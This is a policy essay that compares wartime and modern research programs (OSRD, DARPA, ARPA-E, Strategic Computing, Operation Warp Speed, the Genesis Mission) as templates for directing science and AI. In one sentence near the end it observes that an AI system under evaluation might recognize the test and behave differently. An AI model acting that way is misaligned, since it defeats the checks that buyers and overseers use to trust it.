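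Patent terms remained a problem even after the NDRC wrote the second clause. Many firms helped with malaria research but never signed formal contracts, perhaps because medical contracts used the short form. They submitted compounds in confidence instead. The program's head, William Mansfield Clark, wanted to protect the companies' secrets, while Bush wanted wider disclosure. The CMR got the compounds but could not share everything it knew about them.

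Some medical researchers tested drugs and vaccines on prisoners and people in institutions, in ways that modern rules would forbid. The OSRD had little red tape, which helped it move quickly, but some of the rules that slow research today protect people from such experiments.

### The Genesis Mission beside the OSRD

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's November executive order, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but what followed looks much more like the OSRD.

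The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) confirmed that sum and the number of participating agencies. On the same day, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 awards, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. The department called the response the largest to any funding opportunity in its history but did not say how many applications it received. Wright put the number at more than 5,000, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, so fewer than 6 percent succeeded.

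Those 278 awards account for about $250 million, or 5 percent, of the $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Much of the rest belongs to other agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department alone expects to commit more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027.

Bush ran one agency with its own budget. Under Trump's order, the secretary of energy runs the mission inside his department, and the President's science adviser leads it across the government. The order gives neither of them control over other agencies' budgets. Congress has also been less generous than it was during the war. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of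 about $468 million for the department's Genesis work.

**Priority-setting.** The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, which other agencies could then add to. The list had 26 in February 2026 and 33 by July, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, old space data and the design of nuclear weapons components. The order requires the secretary to update the list every year, but not to rank it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) gives the mission's overall goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is not much help in choosing between the challenges, because nearly any successful project would contribute to it. Bush used a narrower test, whether a project would be ready during the war.

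**Choice of researchers.** The Energy Department's process resembles the CMR's, with outside teams proposing projects and experts reviewing them. It is more open than the NDRC's practice of approaching the institutions it already thought best, and the department publicized responses from all 50 states. It is also slower, partly because the department had to read 5,000 applications, while the NDRC picked its own contractors. The department called for applications in March 2026 and announced its choices in late July, but it still had to negotiate each award before paying anyone.

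**Incentives.** Small Genesis Mission teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, while large teams get three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Huxiu reports that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth of the small projects to reach the second phase, and that some scientists worry teams will chase quick results they can show off. OSRD contracts were often shorter than nine months, but researchers whose work was going well could usually expect an extension. A Genesis team can do good work and still miss the second phase because so few places are available.

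The flow of money between government and companies has partly reversed. The OSRD paid firms' costs and overhead. For Genesis, companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, expertise and cash by July 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department did not say how much each partner had promised. Industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion by November, according to FedScoop. These pledges are hard to compare with federal spending, because a company's price for a computing credit may be well above what the credit costs to provide. Companies that apply for awards must pay 20 to 50 percent of a project's costs, according to Granted (2026), a website for grant applicants.

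The order leaves the patent question open and requires the secretary to write policies on ownership and licensing, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. The OSRD's rule of thumb, which gave more rights to the side that contributed more, would be difficult to apply because in a typical project a university might supply the question, a company the model, and the government the data and the supercomputer.

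**Coordination.** The Department of Energy's main tool is a shared computing platform. With one login, researchers can choose among commercial AI models, use national laboratories' data and run simulations. This should make sharing easier than it was at the OSRD, where security rules limited what one division could tell another. The department has also announced a $1 billion partnership with Japan. Relying on companies' models carries a risk, though. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was among the first collaborators but was no longer on the mission's list by March 2026, after a dispute with the Defense Department led to a governmentwide ban.

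Some of the challenges have an obvious customer who would use the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs wants models that detect disease earlier in its own patients, and it can tell researchers whether the models work in its hospitals. Other challenges, such as designing new materials, are for industries that have varied needs and no seat on a committee. The order requires annual reports on commercialization, but it does not create anything like the OSRD office that sent scientists into the field with their equipment.

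The programs differ most in how much research capacity they direct. The OSRD's projects involved more than three quarters of the country's leading physicists, so its priorities largely determined what American physicists worked on. The $2.5 billion that industry has pledged to Genesis is about a third of one percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. That comparison is loose, since the pledges include things other than computing and may cover several years. But even if the Energy Department ranked its 33 challenges perfectly, the companies would still decide how to use nearly all of their computing power.

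## The case for independent program managers, from DARPA

Somebody would have to understand all 33 scientific challenges to rank them well, and admirers of DARPA doubt that anyone can. They would prefer many program managers, each with a separate goal and the power to end projects that are not working.

The argument is mostly about who controls the money. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) says that federal funders tend to avoid risk, and favors giving control of research funds to the people who design the research. It cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who thinks this control is a big part of why the agency's model works. The paper also recommends privately managed research organizations, but DARPA is a government agency, so its record supports only the point about control.

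### How a program runs

DARPA hires its program managers from universities and companies for a limited term. Much of their independence dates from the tenure of Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961 and let office directors and program managers run the research. A manager who will soon return to a university or a company presumably has less reason to defend a failing program to protect a career at the agency.

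A new program manager needs a goal. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs's 2010 study of DARPA's microelectronics office, describes managers looking for one by visiting military bases, inviting leading scientists to discuss a problem, and asking researchers what might soon be possible. In the 1990s, Jason Woo of UCLA showed one manager a graph, with only two points, of how adding germanium to silicon changed an electrical property of the material. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program", and Woo faxed him a third the next day. The manager sent Woo a small grant and gave about $2 million to a researcher at IBM who had been studying the same effect. Chipmakers later used silicon-germanium in mainstream production.

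The manager then has to persuade the director to pay for a program. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for judging proposals. The current version, in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, has eight, which amount to:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
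4. Who would benefit, and how much would success matter to them?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How much time does it need?
8. Which tests, halfway through and at the end, will show whether it worked?

These questions make a proposal easier to reject. The last one also makes a program easier to stop, because the manager has agreed in advance on what would count as failure. The questions do not help much in comparing a good battery program with a good vaccine program.

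Once the director agrees, the manager publishes a call for proposals and chooses outside teams. The wording of the call can influence who works together. One manager said he never told anyone to team up with a particular partner, but he required a manufacturing process that commercial chip plants could use. This gave university researchers a reason to find an industrial partner.

Contracting can be slow. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, Roland and Shiman report that the terms of their own contract took eight months to settle, through a chain that included a Navy center, a subcontracting company and Duke University. They concluded that DARPA had few bureaucrats because it had contracted out its bureaucracy. By comparison, OSRD contractors usually began work on a letter of intent.

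DARPA then reviews the teams' progress. One program in the 2000s aimed to use light to carry data inside computer chips. Teams had nine months to demonstrate working devices. Those that passed had two years to design and test networks of the devices, with measurable targets every six months. A third phase dealt with moving the technology out of DARPA.

Managers can fund parallel routes and drop the ones that fail. One manager persuaded the director to fund six teams on a very risky problem because he had no idea which design would succeed, if any. He explained that if he had funded only four and they had all failed, the two he left out might have been the right ones. Groves reasoned the same way, with a much larger budget.

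The last step is finding a user. DARPA usually takes a technology far enough to show that it can work, then hopes that a company or one of the armed services will pay for the rest of the development. A manager told Fuchs that DARPA had gone back to Intel three or four times about one project before the project reached Intel's board and the company set up a division for it.

### Managers as go-betweens

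Fuchs interviewed about fifty managers, researchers and company representatives about four chip technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. She found that managers, besides choosing whom to fund, hear about unpublished work from people who do not talk to each other, notice what the projects have in common, and bring the researchers together.

DARPA requires teams to present their results to one another at workshops. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded a chip-materials company, and Bernard Meyerson of IBM were both leading researchers on silicon-germanium. They had never published a paper or filed a patent together, but because both took DARPA money, each had to tell the other what he was doing. DARPA's support also made it easier for researchers to get money elsewhere. A professor said that the National Science Foundation usually provided funding after DARPA had paid for the risky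 early work.

This may reduce the variety that parallel routes are supposed to provide. Another professor complained angrily that companies at a DARPA workshop had told each other their plans and were all doing the same thing. An industry researcher saw this as necessary, since no chip company could introduce a major change without its suppliers and competitors. Both could be right, because chips have to fit into a shared manufacturing system. So much agreement would be more worrying in a field where nobody knows the right approach yet.

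It is also hard to say which version of DARPA other agencies should copy, because its directors ran it differently. Ruina supported basic research that had no immediate military use. Heilmeier demanded concrete results and scrutinized the agency's orders in what people called a "wire brushing". Tony Tether, the director from 2001, cut universities' share of the money by nearly half, introduced reviews every six to nine months that could end a project, and often required established companies to lead the teams. Computing researchers protested that the old DARPA was gone. Fuchs argues that the program managers kept their methods but mostly used them to coordinate companies across an industry, instead of scientists with new ideas.

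Her study explains how managers influence research, but it is weaker evidence that their influence helps. Two of the four technologies had reached mainstream production, and experts considered the other two promising, so the sample contained no clear failures. IBM had also been studying silicon-germanium before DARPA contacted it.

### Testing the model on energy startups

The US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2009 as a version of DARPA for energy technology, and researchers can compare the startups it funded with ones it didn't. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 startups that received ARPA-E money in 2010 and compares them with other young clean-energy companies, in a dataset of 1,287 startups. The comparison companies included promising applicants that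 ARPA-E had rejected and startups funded by a more conventional Energy Department office.

The ARPA-E startups went on to file far more patents. Because companies that already patent a lot are likely to continue, the researchers adjusted for earlier patents, earlier venture capital, age and type of technology. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the coefficient is the logarithm of a ratio. The coefficient for ARPA-E funding was about 0.7:

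e^0.7 ≈ 2

The funded startups filed successful applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. The result held in a smaller sample of 238 closely matched companies, where the plausible range was 1.5 to 3.2 times the rate.

Money alone probably does not explain this, because startups with grants from the conventional office had no such advantage. Active management might explain it, but Goldstein and colleagues could not rule out that ARPA-E's managers were good at spotting inventive companies. An earlier study had found that the managers' own judgment affected funding decisions more than outside reviewers' scores did, and that judgment may draw on things that do not appear in a dataset. Good selection would be a success for an agency too, but it would be a reason to hire good judges rather than to give them power to manage projects closely. Patents are also an awkward measure here,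 because ARPA-E celebrates them and may encourage its companies to file.

The business results were less impressive. ARPA-E startups did not differ significantly from other clean-energy startups in venture capital raised, survival, or the chance of being bought or going public. The sample was too small to rule out an effect, and the plausible range for venture capital ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised. ARPA-E startups did better than rejected applicants, but that is a weak test because the rejected companies raised only about a quarter as much venture capital as startups that had not applied, after adjustment for age and type of technology.

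The patent result may partly reflect the choice of field. Nine of the 25 ARPA-E startups (36 percent) worked on energy storage, compared with 6 percent of all the clean-energy startups. The researchers compared companies within 19 types of technology, so the result isn't just due to battery companies patenting more. But categories such as energy storage are broad, and ARPA-E deliberately looks for topics within them that other funders have neglected. Choosing the topic is part of a manager's job, so this design cannot fully separate the effect of choosing a good topic from the effect of running the program well.

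The study covers one year of awards, and only startups. The 25 companies belonged to a first group of 60 awardees, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*. Every company in the comparison also worked on clean energy, so the results are little help in deciding whether the model would suit medicine or AI. Goldstein herself said, in a University of Cambridge announcement of the study, that the model is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that there was no evidence it would work well as a general science fund. (Britain has since set up an agency of this type, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA.)

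One plausible reason for the weak business results is that ARPA-E has no customer like the military. DARPA's managers can try to interest the armed services in what they develop, but an energy startup has to sell electricity or fuel in competition with established companies that make the same product.

### Strategic Computing, DARPA's attempt to direct AI research

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA's Strategic Computing program spent about $1 billion, on top of the agency's usual computing budget, to build intelligent machines. It is the closest historical precedent for a government program to steer AI, and it combined DARPA's independent managers with a much more ambitious central plan than they normally worked under.

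Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the program as a pyramid, with shared equipment and services at the bottom, then better chips, new computer designs and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Progress at each level would make the next one possible. The planners wanted machines that could run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

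Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the plan to Congress, which was alarmed by Japan's Fifth Generation program for advanced computing. He wanted products that a customer could recognize, so the plan promised three applications. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them as a robotic vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle management software for the Navy.

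Kahn and Cooper never settled whether the research or the applications should set the pace. Kahn wanted to follow promising results, while Cooper wanted a schedule. Lynn Conway, whom DARPA hired to carry out the plan, included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timeline in it. All three left within months of each other in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts at a management scheme for the program, none of which lasted long. One manager planned to have a single contractor combine the AI software and install it in the applications, but he left before the plan was ready, and his successors did not follow it consistently. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made this work harder.

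The program delivered a good deal:

- **Computers.** DARPA backed machines that split a problem among many processors working at once, when many experts doubted that the approach had a future. In March 1991 Thinking Machines, a company it supported, claimed a speed record of 5.2 billion calculations per second. Two months later, an Intel machine built with DARPA money reached 8.6 billion.
- **Speech recognition.** By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize a vocabulary of a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in almost real time. It could not yet cope with noise or natural grammar.
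- **Shared tools.** A service called MOSIS, which Kahn had started funding before the program began, manufactured chips that university researchers had designed. At least 150 sites used Mach, an operating system for machines with many processors.

It did not deliver machine intelligence, or the three applications in the form Cooper had promised. The main obstacle was software. The plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers could write one for a particular job, but not the general-purpose version the applications needed. The fast new computers did not solve this, because most AI problems of the time had to be solved step by step and were difficult to divide among processors.

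In the late 1980s, Jack Schwartz, who then ran DARPA's computing office, cut the funding for expert systems because they were making too little progress. DARPA's admirers want managers to make this kind of decision. But the plan's applications depended on expert systems, so the cut also removed something the rest of the plan needed. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored some of the money for more modest work. A manager with an independent program can end a project and lose only that project, but the same freedom can do much more damage in a plan where every part depends on the others.

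The program also complicates the case for short terms. Kahn had been at DARPA for ten years when he first proposed the program, and Stephen Squires, who in Roland and Shiman's view arguably had the most successful management scheme, had been there for ten years by the time it ended. Squires gave new ideas small budgets, which he increased as the projects showed results. He also preferred to improve a machine one component at a time, so that he could tell what each change had done. Intel's record-breaking computer came out of a series of prototypes built this way. Neither Squires nor Kahn left a method that others could readily adopt.

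His discretion also had drawbacks. By 1993 Thinking Machines and Intel had about two thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers, and competitors accused DARPA of favoritism. In May of that year, a GAO report criticized DARPA for putting too much into hardware while the software was still primitive, and confirmed that the agency had made no major purchases of new machines from the two companies' rivals. The program ended on June 30. Squires lost his job in August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

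Better management might not have been enough. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern plausibly suggests that the program ran into bottlenecks that nobody could have removed at the time. The plan tied its hardware and software together, so it had to be right about both. The neural networks that now dominate AI suit parallel computers far better than expert systems did, so the bet on hardware looks better today than it did in 1993, and the bet on software looks worse.

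Roland and Shiman conclude that, in research this basic, a funder should develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. That fits DARPA's usual way of working and would have avoided most of the trouble with the pyramid. But DARPA would also have had to give up the promise that won over Congress, a set of working machines for the Army, Navy and Air Force.

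## The case for buying results in advance, from Operation Warp Speed

DARPA promised Congress working machines and then had to manage the research that was supposed to produce them. A government that can describe what it wants can instead leave the research to companies and promise to buy the result.

A company considering a vaccine for a new disease faces two risks. The vaccine may not work, or it may work but sell little because a rival finishes first or the outbreak ends. An *advance purchase commitment* is a buyer's promise to pay for a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets stated conditions. This removes much of the second risk. The buyer can also take on part of the first by paying for trials and factories before anyone knows the results. Either way, the company keeps its own scientists and methods, and the government steers the research by choosing what to buy. Officials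 can do this without knowing how to make a vaccine, as long as they can recognize a good one.

### Choosing the candidates

Warp Speed was less hands-off than this argument suggests, because officials chose the sellers. They also negotiated a different price with each company instead of setting one price cap for all. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* takes this as a sign that the government cared more about getting vaccines than about the sellers' market power.

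Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief adviser, and his colleague Matthew Hepburn wanted eight vaccine candidates, two from each of four *platforms*, which are methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt from one disease to another. They explained the selection in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (August 2020), excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) lists the three selection criteria. A candidate needed promising data from the laboratory, animals or early human trials. It had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020 and deliver results by mid-2021. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, which would have excluded an excellent vaccine that was slow to manufacture.

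Warp Speed announced six candidates, on three platforms:

- **mRNA** vaccines (Pfizer with BioNTech, and Moderna) carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, which then make a harmless piece of the virus for the immune system to learn from.
- **Viral vector** vaccines (Janssen and AstraZeneca) deliver such instructions inside a different virus that can no longer reproduce.
- **Protein** vaccines (Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK) contain the piece of virus itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

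According to GAO, no licensed vaccine had used either of the first two platforms, while the third was already used in hepatitis B vaccines. Operation Warp Speed never selected a candidate for the fourth platform, a live virus that can still reproduce in the body.

### What Pfizer and Moderna agreed to

Pfizer's contract was close to a pure advance purchase commitment. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). It would pay on delivery, and only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized the vaccine. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because it was unsafe or ineffective, the government could end the agreement at no cost. Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine under Warp Speed.

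Moderna, a much smaller company, got $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work. In August it got a contract for another 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with payments as it reached milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized anything. It would earn a bonus of $3 a dose if authorization came by January 31, 2021, and it met that deadline by six weeks. Spreading the April award over the first 100 million doses adds $4.30 to the price of each:

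$12.25 + $3.00 + $4.30 = $19.55

So the government paid Moderna at least as much per dose as it paid Pfizer, but it would have lost much of the Moderna money if the vaccine had failed.

In return for sharing the risk, the government got more access. Moderna and the four other companies that took development money let officials into their factories, but Pfizer did not. The same five also accepted an unusual clause requiring them to license the vaccine's formula and know-how to another manufacturer, which would produce it for the government, if they went bankrupt or decided to stop making it. The clause did not cover price increases or ordinary production trouble. Defense Department officials expected competition among several vaccines to keep prices down.

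The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. A promise to buy may be enough for a rich company, while a smaller one needs cash during development. But both vaccines worked, and Pfizer had other governments to sell to, so these two contracts don't show what either company would have done on different terms.

The table shows the first production contract with each company. Each contract was for 100 million doses, enough for 50 million people, or 100 million people with Janssen's single-dose vaccine.

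| Company | Platform | Contract | Payments before authorization | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | No | In use since December |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Yes | In use since December |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1.0 billion | Yes | FDA authorization on February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Yes | Some trial results, no request to the FDA |
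| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Yes | Results from Britain, none yet from the US trial |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | Yes | Large trial not yet begun, after weak early results |

The last three contracts add up to $4.6 billion, more than half of the total, and by late March 2021 they had not produced a vaccine that Americans could use. They were not necessarily mistakes, because the protein vaccines looked like the cautious choice in the summer of 2020, and Groves had hedged in a similar way at Oak Ridge.

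### Carrying the risk

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, because the later stages cost the most. Under Warp Speed the stages overlapped. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing its second-stage results before starting the final trial, but this time it took three weeks. Developers still ran small safety trials before the large ones, and much of the added risk was therefore financial.

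The companies also used at-risk production, as Groves's contractors had. By January 2021 five of the six had begun commercial-scale manufacturing, although only two had an authorized vaccine.

Money could not immediately create more factories or trained staff, so the government got more involved than a buyer usually does. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government therefore gave the companies' orders priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend two plants 16 quality-control staff.

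Officials told GAO that the ratings were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, though HHS attributed shortages mainly to worldwide demand.

Whether Warp Speed met its target depends on which target one uses. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses of vaccine by the end of 2020", which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By August he and Hepburn were aiming for 300 million doses in the first half of 2021. The companies had released 63.7 million by January 31, and 226 million by March 29. Output had by then risen from about 8 million doses a week to 24 million, and at that rate the total would pass 300 million in about three more weeks:

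(300 − 226) ÷ 24 ≈ 3.1

The program was therefore on course to meet the August target about two months early. The vaccines had worked on the first attempt, with about 95 percent efficacy, and the early shortfall came from manufacturing.

### How much safety six candidates bought

Suppose a buyer funds *n* candidates, each with probability *p* of success, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

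1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of success (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent with six candidates and would have been 94 percent with the eight that Slaoui and Hepburn planned. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* uses a similar measure to compare sets of vaccine platforms, but with estimates from experts.

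But Warp Speed's candidates were not independent. Two vaccines on the same platform can fail for the same reason. Suppose each platform has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and a candidate on a sound platform has a 60 percent chance of working. Each candidate's overall chance is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent. Both candidates on a platform fail if the platform is unsound, or if it is sound and they fail separately:

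0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.58

With three such platforms, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.58³, or 80 percent.

The six vaccines also trained the immune system to recognize the same target, the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. If that had been the wrong target, all six could have failed together. The table adds a 75 percent chance that the target is right, and raises a candidate's chance on a sound platform to 80 percent so that its overall chance stays at 30 percent.

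| Six candidates, each with a 30 percent chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 88% |
| Two on each of three platforms | 80% |
| Two on each of three platforms, all with one target | 64% |
| All on one platform | 50% |

In the third row, six candidates protect the buyer about as well as three independent ones would (66 percent), and adding more candidates could not raise the figure above 75 percent. Adding a vaccine with a different target would help more than adding a seventh against the spike protein.

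Companies also shared factories. Emergent BioSolutions made the bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca, and Catalent filled vials for both Moderna and Janssen. An accident at Catalent could have held up two vaccines that had almost nothing in common scientifically.

The formula also overstates the odds because one success was not enough. At 100 million doses per contract, the government needed three successes to reach 300 million. With six independent candidates at 30 percent each, the chance of three or more is only 26 percent. The government reduced this problem by ordering more from the winners, and by April 2021 it had contracts for 300 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna. But a successful company could not expand its factories quickly, which is a good reason to pay for several factories early.

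### Treatments, tests and hospital wards

Gross and Sampat's complaint that the American response to COVID-19 concentrated on vaccines is partly about buying results in advance. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the two crises and treats top-down priorities and concentrated funding as choices with drawbacks.

Warp Speed's defenders reply that it did more than buy vaccines. Perna (2021), the general who ran its operations, told the Senate that the effort had produced treatments too. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* reports that federal money supported Regeneron's antibody treatment, which entered its final trial in June 2020 and was authorized in November, before any vaccine. Gross and Sampat themselves accept that a decentralized response may have made sense in 2020, when the country had far more capable research institutions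 than in 1940.

That answer is fair for drugs, but it doesn't cover everything on Gross and Sampat's list. An antibody treatment has a manufacturer and a price per dose, like a vaccine, whereas nobody sells a safer way to organize a hospital ward. For a problem like that, paying for the research itself works better, as with the OSRD's study of atabrine.

Tests differ because companies do sell them. *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States* contrasts the strict trial criteria Warp Speed set for vaccines with the free rein the FDA gave makers of diagnostic tests. A government buyer could have set a standard for tests as well.

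Purchases also tend to end once the buyer has the goods. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers liked the program's central leadership, but criticizes the program as temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19. After the first vaccines arrived, the program shifted from research to procurement and distribution, and neglected future needs.

### Proposals to use the method again

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use Warp Speed as a precedent for AI. Its *Preparing for Launch* (2025) calls the program "defensive acceleration", which is close to differential technological development. The paper argues that companies will underinvest in protective technologies whose benefits go to everyone, and that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive. It credits Warp Speed with greatly speeding up the first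 fully approved mRNA vaccine. That vaccine was Pfizer's, and the program did not pay for its development, so the credit has to go to the promise to buy doses and the help with supplies.

The Institute for Progress proposes funding AI-assisted vaccine discovery before AI can help people engineer biological weapons, and automated repair of critical software before AI systems become superhuman hackers. *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of project proposals, includes plans to detect new pathogens, fix insecure open-source code and automatically repeat published scientific studies. In January 2026 the institute called for further ideas, offering writers $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and introductions to philanthropic funders. This money covers only the plans, so someone else would have to pay for results.

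Other proposals borrow less of Operation Warp Speed's method. Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) is about AGI. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, recommends that governments use their purchasing to signal demand for safe and secure AI. This would be a purchase policy, but a signal of demand is weaker than a contract to buy 100 million doses.

Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, advise anyone who wants to copy the program to first check the state of the basic science and the interests of the people involved. Their memo draws on a meeting with Warp Speed's former leaders, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The advice matters because purchase promises reward companies for finishing a product. DARPA awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA platform in 2013, years before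 anyone could have promised to buy a COVID-19 vaccine.

### Could a buyer specify success?

Vaccines were unusually easy to specify. The FDA announced on June 30, 2020, that a vaccine would have to be at least 50 percent effective, according to the online encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Pfizer signed its contract the following month, so it knew roughly what it had to achieve. Large trials could measure the result, and the seller did not grade its own work. (The FDA belongs to HHS, one of the two departments that ran Warp Speed, so the referee was not fully separate from the buyer.)

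Software repair comes closest to this. A contract could require a company to rewrite a widely used program so that it passes the original's tests and contains none of a specified class of memory errors. Computers can check much of that. The Institute for Progress expects AI to advance fastest in fields where people can quickly verify solutions, and quick verification also makes a contract easier to write. A program that met these requirements could still be unsafe in other ways, but vaccines didn't have to be perfect to meet the 50 percent rule either.

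The buyer would also have to make sure people installed the repaired software. By March 27, 2021, the government had distributed 180.6 million vaccine doses, and health workers had reported giving 147.8 million. The gap between delivery and use could be much larger for software, because government agencies are slow to replace old systems. A sensible contract might hold back part of the payment until the new code is running.

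A vaccine against a future engineered virus is harder to buy in advance, since nobody can run a trial for a disease that does not exist. The government could instead buy the ability to respond. For example, it could give companies the genetic sequence of an unfamiliar virus without warning and pay those that produce a safe candidate within a set number of weeks. That would test speed and manufacturing, but not whether the vaccine prevents disease. The Institute for Progress also thinks vaccines might arrive too late in the worst pandemics, so it wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders and customers.

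"Safe AI" is not yet defined precisely enough to specify in a purchase contract. A 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the government first define its research priorities for AI assurance and security. A buyer could ask for something narrower, such as resistance to a secret set of attacks, but an AI system might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a vaccine cannot do. AGI is a poor product to order for other reasons. The Washington Examiner article's definition of it is as open to argument as the U.S.-China Commission's, and AI companies already expect a market for it without a government promise to buy.

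Buying from automated researchers could work well where the result is easy to check. A government could offer a price for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, or for a material with stated properties, whether people or AI systems did the work. It would still need to check whether the competing teams were using the same AI model, because they might then all miss the same thing, and five teams could give it little more protection against failure than one. For some research, no one can describe the product at the start. When Jason Woo showed a DARPA manager two points on a graph, a small grant to find out what came next was more useful than an offer to buy a result would have been.

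## The case against using these programs as models

Critics of these precedents make two complaints that are easy to confuse. Some think the programs have little to teach because most modern problems are unlike building a bomb or buying a vaccine. Anyone who wants a crash program for clean energy, for example, has to explain how it would get people to use the results. Others think the comparison between AI and the bomb is quite good, and see it as a reason for caution. A proposal for a national project to build superintelligence therefore has to account for China's response.

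### Getting people to use the results

Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) point out in *Technology policy and global warming* that the government was the only customer for both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. An electric car, by contrast, reduces emissions only if millions of people choose it over the cars they already know.

In a version of the essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Mowery and colleagues explain why buyers hesitate to adopt a new energy technology, which usually has to replace something that works. A power company knows what its old plant costs to run and how often it breaks down, but it can only guess how a new one will compare. Early versions also tend to be expensive and unreliable, as computers were in the 1950s, and they improve largely because people use them. The price of fossil fuel leaves out the damage from emissions, which makes the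 old technology look cheaper than it is. A better design from a government laboratory would not remove any of these obstacles.

The three economists do want the government to steer research, but they prefer examples from farming, medicine and computing, where public money helped technologies spread. American farm advisers, for instance, showed farmers new methods. The armed forces paid high prices for early computer chips and often made suppliers share their know-how with a second manufacturer. The economists also cite DARPA, then called ARPA, as a good example. British and French scientists had helped develop computer networking and had prototypes by the early 1970s, but ARPA's network improved faster because it was larger and connected a wider variety of institutions.

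Even a single government customer may not be enough. In 1971 a report by Lord Rothschild led the British government to move much of the Medical Research Council's money to the health department, which was supposed to commission research as a customer would. The department lacked the expertise to decide what to ask for, and the government abandoned the arrangement for medical research ten years later. The OSRD avoided this problem by having scientists and officers work out the requirements together.

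### When a crash program fits

Richard Nelson, one of the three economists, had asked a broader version of the same question in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*. He asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not fix its inner-city schools. He thought politics was part of the answer, but also that some problems are hard to solve through research. Engineers could test a rocket and agree on whether it worked, while educators disagreed about what good teaching was and could not easily copy it from one school to another.

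Mowery and colleagues cite a 2007 study of vaccine research that gives two conditions for a centralized "mission mode": the way forward should be fairly clear, and the development work should be inherently large. When nobody knows the best route, central decisions can shut out better ideas.

By 1942 physicists had good reason to think that enough uranium-235 would explode, but they did not know how to make enough of it. The Manhattan Project funded several methods because nobody knew which would succeed. Money and parallel efforts can reduce that kind of uncertainty.

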